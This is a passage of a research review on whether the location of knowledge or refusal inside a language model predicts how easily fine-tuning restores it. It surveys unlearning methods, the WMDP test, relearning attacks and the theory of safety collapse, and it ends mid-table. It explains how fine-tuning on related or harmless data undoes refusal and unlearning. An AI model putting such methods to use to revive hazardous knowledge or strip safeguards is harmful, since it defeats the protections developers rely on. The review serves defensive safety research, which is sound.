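# Does Localization of a Behavior Predict How Easily Fine-Tuning Can Restore It?

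## What "localized" and "restored" mean

Large language models learn from text, and some of what they learn is unwelcome, such as laboratory methods for dangerous pathogens, techniques for breaking into computers, and stereotypes about social groups. Developers respond by training models to refuse harmful requests, or by unlearning, which means further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. With either method, a short round of additional training can often bring the unwanted behavior back. Researchers have traced some behaviors to a small part of the network and found others spread across much of it. If a behavior's location predicted how easily it returns, a developer could inspect a model before release and estimate how long a safeguard would last. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "localized" and "restored" mean, and researchers use both words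 in more than one way.

### The parts of a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The model's weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing a model's components, describes each layer as two blocks in sequence. An attention block moves information between token positions. A feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can break down its activations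 at any point into contributions from earlier blocks.

An MLP consists of many neurons. Each neuron has incoming weights that respond to some pattern and outgoing weights, called its value vector, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier research in assuming that these value vectors are the main store of facts. It lists its neglect of attention layers as one of its limitations.

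We can also picture the residual stream at one position as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across many activations. Models represent more features than they have neurons, so a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A direction may therefore capture a concept that no neuron captures alone.

Fine-tuning is continued training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can change every weight, but a common variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less computing power. LoRA freezes the original weights and, for each weight matrix it adapts, trains two small matrices whose product is added to the original. *LoRA* (2021) reports training up to 10,000 times fewer weights on GPT-3, which has 175 billion. An attacker with modest hardware can therefore fine-tune a large model if its weights are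 public or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

### Unlearning methods and the WMDP test

Unlearning uses two datasets, a forget set whose influence should be removed and a retain set on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would produce such a model but takes too much compute when the model is large, so most methods fine-tune the existing model instead. Three of these methods recur throughout the research on relearning.

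Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set instead of lowering it. It has no built-in stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each forget example as a bad answer and computes the ratio of the probability the current model gives it to the probability the original model gave it. As that ratio falls, the example's gradient shrinks, so text the model has already unlearned stops moving the weights further from the original.

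Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on a model's activations rather than its output. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) chose one layer and trained the model so that hazardous text produces activations there close to a fixed, scaled-up random vector. Later layers then receive noise whenever the subject is hazardous. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on harmless text near their original values. RMU updates weights in only three layers, and Li, Pan and colleagues conclude from this that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

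The same group built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that much of this research relies on. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, with 3,668 questions in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions avoid the most sensitive material and cover prerequisite or closely related knowledge instead. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge needed to build a weapon, but a high score does not show that it could work out how to build one. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, RMU cut accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

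### Few weights, few layers or few directions

Lee and colleagues define localization broadly, as identifying the components of a model responsible for specific knowledge or behavior. A component may be a set of individual weights, a set of layers, or a direction in activation space. A behavior that occupies a small part of the model by one of these measures can occupy a large part by another.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people in order to test unlearning methods. Training on each group of people could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, which were scattered over every layer except the last two. Each group's details are therefore localized to a few weights but not to a few layers, and a defender searching for the right layer would find nearly all of them equally involved.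 "Few" is relative, since 5% comes to roughly 300 million weights in the larger model.

RMU, by contrast, edits only three neighboring layers, but an edit of that kind can still change well over a hundred million weights.

A behavior represented by a single direction in a model's activations can still depend on weights across much of the network's depth. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models follow instructions. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts with an instruction and the same prompts without it to get a single direction representing the instruction. Then they copied the weights of one component at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its untuned predecessor, kept the input fixed, and measured how much of that direction came back. Early components were the likely sources. Attention heads (the parallel units of an attention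 block) in the middle layers gathered the contributions of these early components into the direction, and later components turned it into text. A component can also matter greatly in the activations because it collects or amplifies a signal from upstream, while its own weights store little of the ability. Editing that component would interrupt the behavior but leave its source in place.

### Inferred and planted locations

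In an ordinary model, researchers have to infer where a piece of knowledge is stored. Ablation switches a component off and measures how much the behavior declines. Patching disrupts the behavior first, then tests which components can bring it back. In a well-known version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the experimenter adds noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer completes the sentence with "Seattle", then restores the original activations one place at a time and records which restorations bring the answer back. Both procedures give causal evidence, but each component needs its own run of the model, so searching millions of neurons takes a lot of computation. Gradient attribution avoids those separate runs by estimating how sensitive the output is to each component. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the effect of a tiny change scales up proportionally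 to a large one.

Redundancy causes another problem. If either of two components can carry a behavior alone, switching off one changes nothing, so ablating components one at a time will miss both. This method can therefore fail to detect a representation that is distributed this way.

One inference method also cannot validate another. Boglioni and colleagues point out that scoring a localization method against the neurons chosen by an attribution method measures only whether the two agree. They instead plant the knowledge by choosing the weights first, then letting training on the target data change only those. Lee and colleagues did something similar with 10% of the value vectors. Planting gives an experimenter a known location to compare with, but it is less realistic, since ordinary training lets every weight change and may store knowledge quite differently. Lee and colleagues say it is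 unclear whether their findings carry over to models trained in the normal way, and the same doubt applies to any planted design.

### Measuring restoration

A relearning attack is fine-tuning that aims to bring removed knowledge back. Its outcome can be described by its cost or by its yield. The recovery budget is the number of examples or training steps needed to reach a stated level. The recovered fraction is the share of the lost performance that returns after a stated amount of training. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses the fraction in its plainest form, after an attack with 40 examples and at most 64 steps:

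$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{relearned} - \text{unlearned}}{\text{original} - \text{unlearned}}$$

Zero means that nothing came back, and one means that everything did.

Suppose a model answers 65% of hazardous questions correctly, unlearning lowers this to 30%, and a brief fine-tuning run raises it to 58%. Unlearning removed 35 percentage points and fine-tuning regained 28 of them, so the recovered fraction is 28/35, or 80%.

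Other studies would measure the same recovery differently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) counts the accuracy regained, which here is 28 points. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give the original model the same fine-tuning, then divide the attacked model's accuracy by the original's. If the original stays at 65% after fine-tuning, their "recovery rate" is 58/65, or 89%.

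| Measure | Right after unlearning (30%) | After fine-tuning (58%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy regained (*TRIAGE*) | 0 points | 28 points |
| Recovered fraction (*Contrastive Representation Shaping*) | 0% | 80% |
| Ratio to the original model (Deeb and Roger) | 46% | 89% |

The bottom row starts at 46% before any attack, partly because guessing alone gives 25% on a four-choice test. Deeb and Roger's headline result, that fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining, is therefore not the same as a recovered fraction of 88%. The recovery is still large, but the 88% can't be compared directly with recovered fractions.

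Training budgets need as much care. In a small experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited different parts of a model to suppress one memorized secret. They then trained the model on the secret and counted the steps until it gave the secret a probability above 90%. This took one step after an edit to the value matrix, two after an edit to the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and three after an edit to the feed-forward block. The unedited model needed two. These differences are too small to show much about location. When the researchers instead trained on background text from the same domain, without the secret, the edited model stayed below a probability of 0.3% for all fifty steps. The choice of training data therefore raised the budget needed from one step to more than fifty.

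Recovery also depends on the attacker's data and learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, so a fine-tuning budget means little unless both are reported. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports negligible recovery at a learning rate of 0.000005 and recovery at 0.00001 and above. The strongest attack data mixed the forgotten examples with retained ones, and indirect substitutes recovered far less.

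Fine-tuning that restores a behavior may have revived old knowledge or taught the material again. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time alone can't distinguish the two because it has no baseline. In their own test, the attacker trains the model on 628 of the forgotten facts, and the model is scored on 157 others that nobody could guess from the first set. Any of those 157 facts that return must still have been in the weights.

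Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, combine this separation of training and test facts with a reference model that never saw the forget set. They run the same attack on the reference model and subtract its gain. Their budget is the first step at which the average probability of the correct answers reaches half its original level. That threshold works for probabilities because they can fall close to zero, but it would work poorly for WMDP. In the invented case, half of the original 65% is 32.5%, and the model already scored 30% before the attack, so a gain of 2.5 points would reach the threshold. A reference model is also available only when the experimenters inserted the knowledge themselves, as with the fictitious authors that Song and colleagues used. For hazardous knowledge absorbed during pretraining, building one would mean retraining a large model from scratch.

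A low recovery figure can also mislead. In the *TRIAGE* experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU left general behavior mostly intact, and the attack regained 27 points of WMDP accuracy. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general ability, not because they had become resistant to relearning. A recovery figure therefore needs a measure of general ability alongside it.

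### Abilities and the mechanisms that suppress them

The thing localized may be either the target ability, which is the harmful knowledge or behavior itself, or the suppression mechanism, which is whatever training added to keep that ability from showing. Refusal is a familiar example of a suppression mechanism. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the same chemistry knowledge in its weights and have learned only to decline. Some researchers trace much of this learned refusal to a single refusal direction in activation space.

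Localization can help or hurt the defender, depending on whether the chemistry or the refusal is localized. If the chemistry sat in a small set of weights, a developer could in principle erase them and leave the attacker nothing to revive. But an attacker can also exploit localization when the refusal sits in a small part of the network, because disabling that part makes the chemistry available again.

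Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model, but it may only suppress it. Deeb and Roger give a strict criterion for removal. If unlearning truly removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different had it been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. In information-theoretic terms, the unlearned weights and the answer have zero mutual information. Nobody can check this directly in a large model, so researchers use fine-tuning as a proxy and treat information that comes back too easily as hidden rather than removed.

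An edit can also change the right region but only suppress the ability rather than remove it. Lee and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues, who found that existing methods mostly alter how a model retrieves knowledge and leave the value vectors that store it largely unchanged. Showing where an edit was made therefore doesn't establish where the ability is located, or vice versa.

### Three hypotheses

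Most claims about location and relearning amount to one of three hypotheses.

The clean-removal hypothesis holds that a localized ability can be removed without much damage and will then stay removed. To test this, researchers could edit the true location in one model and an equally large random region in another, until both have forgotten equally well. If the hypothesis is right, the first model should keep more of its other knowledge and need a larger recovery budget than the second, ideally as large as that of a model that never learned the material. An experiment that tracks only the trade-off between forgetting and retention tests whether the removal spared other knowledge, not whether the removed knowledge stays out.

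According to the cheap-undo hypothesis, the more concentrated a suppressing change is, the less fine-tuning it takes to reverse. This could be tested on a series of models that suppress the same ability equally well at the start but differ in how widely the change is spread over weights, layers or directions. Concentrated changes should take fewer examples or steps to reverse, and reversing only the small changed region should restore most of the behavior. If widely spread changes could be reversed just as fast, that would count against the hypothesis.

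The null hypothesis is that location predicts neither damage nor recovery. It gains support if edits at a planted location are followed by the same damage and recovery as edits of equal size elsewhere, or if another measurement predicts recovery and adding location doesn't improve the prediction. Negative results with inferred locations are weaker evidence because the localization method may have identified the wrong place.

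The clean-removal and easy-undo hypotheses can both be true, even of one model, because the first is about where an ability is stored and the second is about where a change was made. For example, RMU edits only three layers, so the easy-undo hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning will quickly restore the hazardous knowledge. The clean-removal hypothesis makes no prediction about RMU until someone establishes where that knowledge is stored.

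## Why suppressed behavior returns, and what theory says about concentration

The clean-removal and cheap-undo hypotheses both depend on whether unlearning erases an ability or only suppresses it. Most experiments since 2024 point to suppression, although unlearning methods differ. A theory from early 2026 gives a reason why a concentrated change might be easy to reverse.

### Relearning from data that lacks the answers

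Early relearning attacks trained the model on the forgotten material itself. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead kept the answers to the test questions out of the attack data, as Deeb and Roger did. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model but has only text related to the forgotten material, not the original model or the full forget set.

One experiment used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn 200 question-answer pairs about ten fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark. For each author, the researchers picked one book and removed every pair that mentioned it from the fine-tuning data used in the attack. When asked for famous books by the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on pairs that mentioned only a different book of his, it answered "Le Petit Sultan", as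 the original model had. In a similar experiment, the model was fine-tuned on Harry Potter text without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and it still recovered the name. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, but less often after longer unlearning. On TOFU, the success rate also fell when relearning continued past about 40 steps.

To test hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They fine-tuned unlearned models on this text and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. In another test, the models trained only on general facts about the main characters of a Harry Potter novel, then continued passages from it. The score measured overlap with the real text,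 from 0 to 1. The last column below applies the recovered-fraction formula to their scores.

| Test and original score | Unlearning method | Unlearned | Relearned | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, Zephyr-7B (5.92) | Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 106% |
| WMDP, Zephyr-7B (5.92) | NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 79% |
| WMDP, Llama-3-8B (3.69) | Gradient ascent | 2.41 | 4.00 | 124% |
| WMDP, Llama-3-8B (3.69) | NPO | 1.38 | 3.47 | 90% |
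| Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B (0.84) | Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 | 91% |
| Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B (0.84) | NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 | 85% |

The WMDP fractions probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge came back. The grader scored relevance and quality, so a fluent answer on the right subject could score well without the dangerous detail. Some relearned models also outscored the originals. The Harry Potter test is stricter, since a model can't learn the exact wording of a novel from general facts about its characters.

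A toy experiment suggests how this happens. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorize strings of common names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the strings until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on text that ended at "Anthony" each time and never included "Mark". When the original strings had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 steps of relearning, 48% after 12 steps and 100% after 17. When they had contained it only once, the model never produced it again. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had left the association between them in place, so relearning "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

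Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works best when the attack data is related to the forgotten content. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences can matter more than their subject. They made a model forget the full names of fictitious authors. One attack set contained other questions about the same authors, and included their names. Another consisted of questions about the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered nothing, while training on the second brought names back within a few updates.

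Hu and colleagues also repeated the WMDP unlearning with LoRA and concluded that changing only a small fraction of the parameters made the knowledge easier to recover. Their scores don't clearly support this. With gradient ascent, Zephyr scored 5.2 after relearning when the unlearning had used LoRA and 6.2 when it had changed all the weights. With NPO, the scores were 5.08 and 4.97. To show that one kind of unlearning is easier to reverse, they would have to compare how many relearning steps each takes to reach the same score. With RMU, relearning worked considerably better when the attacker knew which layer the method had targeted. It restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

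### Changes in retrieval and in storage

These attacks show that something survived unlearning, but not what unlearning had changed. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) had already looked for that change in Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Unlearning might change an MLP's value vectors, the coefficients that scale them (how strongly each neuron responds), or the information that attention passes along. The researchers used two fine-tuning methods to unlearn ten familiar concepts from each model. They then restored one of these three components at a time from the original model, in windows of five layers, and measured how far the next-token predictions moved back toward the original ones, with a score of 1 meaning full recovery.

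Restoring the value vectors left the score below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring attention raised it above 0.3 in one model and above 0.4 in the other. Restoring the MLP coefficients in only the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more, and restoring attention and coefficients together raised it above 0.9. Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning had changed retrieval rather than storage.

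The result for value vectors is more convincing than the one for coefficients. Fine-tuning's changes to the value vectors contributed almost nothing to the forgetting. The coefficient result is harder to interpret because the restored coefficients came from the original model's run on the same question. By the last few layers of that run, the answer may be nearly determined, so copying the coefficients could copy the answer too. *TULIP* (2026) describes a related problem with patching. The receiving model may already store the fact, and its later layers could then produce the answer without the patch. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that the copied activations carried the fact.

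Hong and colleagues patched models from only two unlearning methods. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, studied 150 unlearned models from eight methods and found large differences between methods. They copied activations from each unlearned model into the original and measured how much worse the original became at predicting the forgotten answer. They did the same with a baseline model that had never seen the facts, which partly addresses the objection in *TULIP*. Their score runs from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in the baseline model. Among the configurations they compared, a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" scored 0.25, NPO 0.62, RMU 0.67 and the highest-scoring method 0.87. Scores also varied within a single model. One "I don't know" model scored 0.62 on yes/no questions but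 below 0.05 on names, titles and other facts. Suppression and erasure are therefore matters of degree, and a developer can't assume that the result on one test question holds for the rest.

Some suppression is concentrated enough to reverse without fine-tuning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about fictitious authors, then trained them to forget a few of those authors. To find out what unlearning does to activations in general, they trained another copy of each model to forget different authors and recorded how its activations changed at each layer. They then subtracted this change from the first copy's activations at three consecutive layers as it ran, which restored about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. Random directions restored much less. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention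 on the forgotten questions, so these figures are upper limits.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports an even more concentrated case in a very small network. Restoring one output's bias, the single number that sets its activation threshold, partly exposed a suppressed feature. However, the experiment needed a saved copy of the old bias, and the same intervention could fail when the network's internal representation was free to adapt during training.

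### Concentration and the direction of a step

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, set out to explain why fine-tuning on harmless material, such as math problems, can weaken refusal. They describe refusal, or any other trained behavior, by a set of desired responses. The loss is the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to those responses. If Δθ is the change in the weights, then for small changes

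$$\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's responses are to changes in its weights. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the sensitivity along that direction. The sum of the eigenvalues, called the trace, is the total sensitivity.

The formula has no term linear in Δθ because Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts out perfectly trained on the desired responses. At that point the gradient of the loss is zero, so the formula depends only on the loss's curvature. Real models are not perfectly trained, and the paper's appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the loss is at least as large as the quadratic formula minus a small cubic correction. Under either assumption, the formula only describes weights close to the starting point.

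Suppose two models each have n weights and a Fisher matrix with a trace of 100. In the first model, one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are zero. In the second, a hundred eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are zero. Springer and colleagues show that a step of length η in a random direction raises the loss, on average, by η² times the trace divided by 2n. That is 50η²/n in both models, which is tiny when n is in the billions. The average effect of a random step therefore doesn't depend on whether sensitivity is concentrated or spread out.

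A step of length η along the most sensitive direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × η² = 50η² in the first model and by ½ × 1 × η² = 0.5η² in the second. To raise the loss by 0.5, the weights need to move a distance of 0.1 in the first model and 1 in the second. So concentration makes a behavior more fragile when training pushes in the sensitive direction, which is what an attacker tries to do. The distance the weights move is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the direction.

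### The quartic bound

Harmless fine-tuning is not aimed at refusal, so one might expect it to behave like a random step and do little damage. Springer and colleagues give three conditions under which it does damage anyway:

1. Low-rank sensitivity. A small number of directions, which together form the sensitive subspace, account for nearly all of the Fisher matrix's trace, and each has an eigenvalue of at least λ.
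2. Initial orthogonality. The first fine-tuning updates barely move the weights into that subspace, so the training looks safe at the start.
3. Curvature coupling. As the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns, and it turns toward the sensitive subspace. The number γ is a lower limit on the strength of this effect.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, ∇g the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and t the training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If the weights follow the gradient smoothly, their displacement is

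$$\theta(t)-\theta^{*} = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^{2}}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^{3})$$

where θ* stands for the starting weights. By the second condition, the first term almost misses the sensitive subspace. By the third, the next term enters it, and that term grows with t². Since the loss depends on the square of the displacement, it grows with t⁴. Springer and colleagues state that it grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16, and tripling it multiplies the bound by 81. A curve of this shape stays close to zero for a while and then climbs steeply, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly.

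Springer and colleagues' claim that the damage is structurally inevitable depends on the third condition, which already assumes that training bends toward the sensitive subspace. Their contribution is an estimate of how fast the damage grows.

The proof also has a gap, because it subtracts an error term that can be as large as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The quartic growth therefore doesn't follow from the argument as written, though stronger assumptions might remove the cubic term. The stated bound includes λ while the proof ends with γ²t⁴, but this is less of a problem. The formal definition of γ already includes the curvature, and λ reappears if γ measures only the turning of the gradient.

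### Tests of the theory

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their account. To check for low-rank sensitivity, they estimated Fisher matrices for separate modules of two small models from 100 safe responses, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. The method guarantees some of this concentration, because a matrix estimated from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The steep decline among those 100 is better evidence of low-rank sensitivity.

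They also calculated an Overlap Score, which puts the weight change from a finished fine-tuning run into the quadratic formula, without the factor of one half. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and a judge model rated responses to 520 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. The original Llama model scored 1.11. Full fine-tuning raised this to 1.38 on math problems, 3.65 on bad medical advice and 4.51 on openly harmful examples. The Overlap Score was generally higher for datasets that increased harmfulness more. But it did not flag 100 instruction-following examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, and full fine-tuning on these raised Llama's score to 3.70.

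With LoRA, the Overlap Score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture. LoRA also produced exceptions to their claim that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 after LoRA training on either math problems or dialogue summaries, slightly below its original 1.11.

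These experiments test the quadratic formula more than the theory built on it. The Overlap Score requires the weight change, so it can be computed only after fine-tuning, although it can indicate a risk before anyone tests the model's behavior. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which they consider too computationally demanding, and did not track harmfulness over training time to see whether it grows with t⁴. They also did not compare models whose safety behavior is equally strong but differently concentrated, which is the comparison needed to test the cheap-undo hypothesis.

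Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured concentration with better controls in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They compared the Fisher matrix for refusal with the one for science questions in a Llama-type or Qwen-type model of 7 to 8 billion weights, using 100 examples of each. The largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusal and 27% for science. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate at which one safety-trained Llama model complied with harmful requests from 0% to 85.7%. The rate still rose to 54% when the researchers chose the examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, which fits the claim that low initial resemblance offers limited protection.

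Their other measurements fit the theory less well. Springer and colleagues describe a safety-trained model as sitting in a sharply curved region, but Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then increased the curvature in one part of the final layer, by a factor of 11 for refusal and 1.2 for science. Part of this pattern may come from estimating the matrix with gradients for a fixed refusal response, because those gradients shrink when the model already gives that response confidently and grow when it stops.

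Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the damaged one and restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the damage is localized in that layer, but copying its output would restore most of the behavior wherever the damage occurred, because everything the earlier layers computed has to pass through it. Their retraining result is more informative. After the attack with 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0%. The attack had evidently left most of what refusal depends on in place, so refusal could be restored, as well as removed, with few examples.

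*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) casts doubt on the second condition. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for directions in weight space that affect only safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. The main directions in which safety training changed the weights amplified both useful and harmful fine-tuning. When they removed those directions from an update trained on a mixture of math and harmful examples, math ability and harmfulness fell together. They derived their directions from weight changes rather than Fisher matrices, so the two kinds of subspace may differ. But if ordinary learning also uses the sensitive directions, harmless fine-tuning may move the weights along them from the first step. The loss would then grow with t², so doubling the training time would multiply it by 4 instead of 16.

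### Predictions for suppression and for erasure

An attacker who trains a model to comply with harmful requests trains directly against refusal, so the second condition fails and the t² case applies. If the push into the sensitive direction is equally strong, the training time needed to reach a given loss is proportional to 1/√λ. In the example with two Fisher matrices, the model with the single eigenvalue of 100 would reach that loss in a tenth of the time. This supports the cheap-undo hypothesis for a concentrated suppression mechanism if total sensitivity is the same. If total sensitivity differs, a concentrated mechanism with low overall curvature could take longer to undo than a widely spread one with high curvature.

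Research on unlearning gives some indirect evidence that curvature matters, though it concerns a different curvature, that of the model's error on the forget set. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that relearning should be harder where small weight changes have little effect on this error. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested a training method that seeks such flat regions in image classifiers. For one unlearning method, it reduced the accuracy regained on forgotten images from 13.1 to 8.3 percentage points. For another, it made almost no difference (8.6 against 8.5), and at a higher relearning rate the model regained slightly more accuracy with the flat-seeking method. Neither result shows whether the remaining curvature was concentrated or spread out.

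The theory by Springer and colleagues makes no prediction about an erased ability. Its loss measures how quickly a model stops giving the desired responses, whatever it gives instead. For example, two models could refuse to explain nerve-agent synthesis and have the same Fisher matrix for refusal, even if only one still had the chemistry in its weights. The same fine-tuning would break refusal equally fast in both. The model that kept the chemistry could then give a working method, while the other would have to learn the chemistry from the attacker's data. The Fisher matrix for refusal contains no information about how long that would take.

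## Experiments in which the location of the knowledge is known

A test of the clean-removal hypothesis has to compare an edit where the knowledge is stored with an edit elsewhere, so the experimenter must know where it is stored. In an ordinary model, only a localization method can indicate that location.

### Why inferred locations make circular tests

Suppose a researcher uses a localization method to pick the neurons that store certain facts, unlearns the facts in those neurons, and then gets an equally good result with randomly picked neurons. Either the method picked the wrong neurons, or picking the right ones doesn't help. A second localization method can't show which explanation is correct. Judging the chosen neurons by how well unlearning works there would be circular, because it assumes the claim under test, that unlearning works best where the knowledge is stored.

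Lee and colleagues used each of three published localization methods to select 10% of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, then changed only those vectors with NPO. In both models, randomly selected vectors gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than the vectors selected with any of the three methods. That could mean that location is irrelevant, or only that the methods are inaccurate.

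In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted single sentences in models so that they would know where the knowledge was stored. They wanted to test localization methods directly because earlier research on editing facts had found no correlation between the success of an edit and the accuracy of its location. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors across all layers and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then ran five localization methods and measured how many of the trained vectors each one found.

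All five methods did far better than guessing. The best, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons a model can do without while still producing the sentence. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the vectors and the method could select five times that many, it found more than 80% of the vectors that held the sentence in three of the four models. Recall was higher at 0.1% than at 1%, possibly because more concentrated information is easier to find.

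Chang and colleagues also applied the methods to text that the models had memorized in ordinary pretraining. Here the true location is unknown, so they switched off the neurons each method had chosen and measured what the model forgot. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete chose lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target text and by 14.7 points on other memorized texts. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect on either. In GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons chosen for one mailing address damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The method may have been imprecise, or the model may store related texts in shared neurons. If it does, an ordinary model has no set of weights that belongs to one text alone, and planted knowledge is more neatly separated than knowledge learned in pretraining.

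### Unlearning in the true location and in a random one

Chang and colleagues did not use their planted models to test unlearning. Lee and colleagues did, with the TOFU questions about fictitious authors. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model on 90% of the 4,000 question-answer pairs, the retain set, and let every weight change.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the remaining pairs, the forget set.
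3. They made two copies of the model and unlearned the forget set in both. In the first copy, unlearning could change only the vectors that stored the forget set. In the second, it could change only an equally large random set of other vectors.

The model from the first step is the ideal result of unlearning. The second step changed only the chosen vectors, so resetting them would reproduce that model exactly. A perfect solution therefore exists when unlearning updates the true location, but not when it updates the random one, because the vectors that store the forget set are then frozen.

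Lee and colleagues scored the copies by extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer after seeing only a little of it. Good unlearning lowers extraction strength on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. A single measurement can make one method look better than another only because it stopped earlier or later, so they blended each unlearned model's weights with the original's in steps of 5%, plotted forgetting against retention, and calculated the area under the curve. A larger area means more forgetting for the same loss of retained knowledge.

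They repeated this with four unlearning methods. Besides NPO and RMU, they used weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives the most weight to the words the model predicts most confidently, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The table gives the average area over five random choices of vectors.

| Method | Llama, true location | Llama, random location | p-value | OLMo, true location | OLMo, random location | p-value |
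|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.66 | 0.568 | 0.561 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.37 | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.62 |

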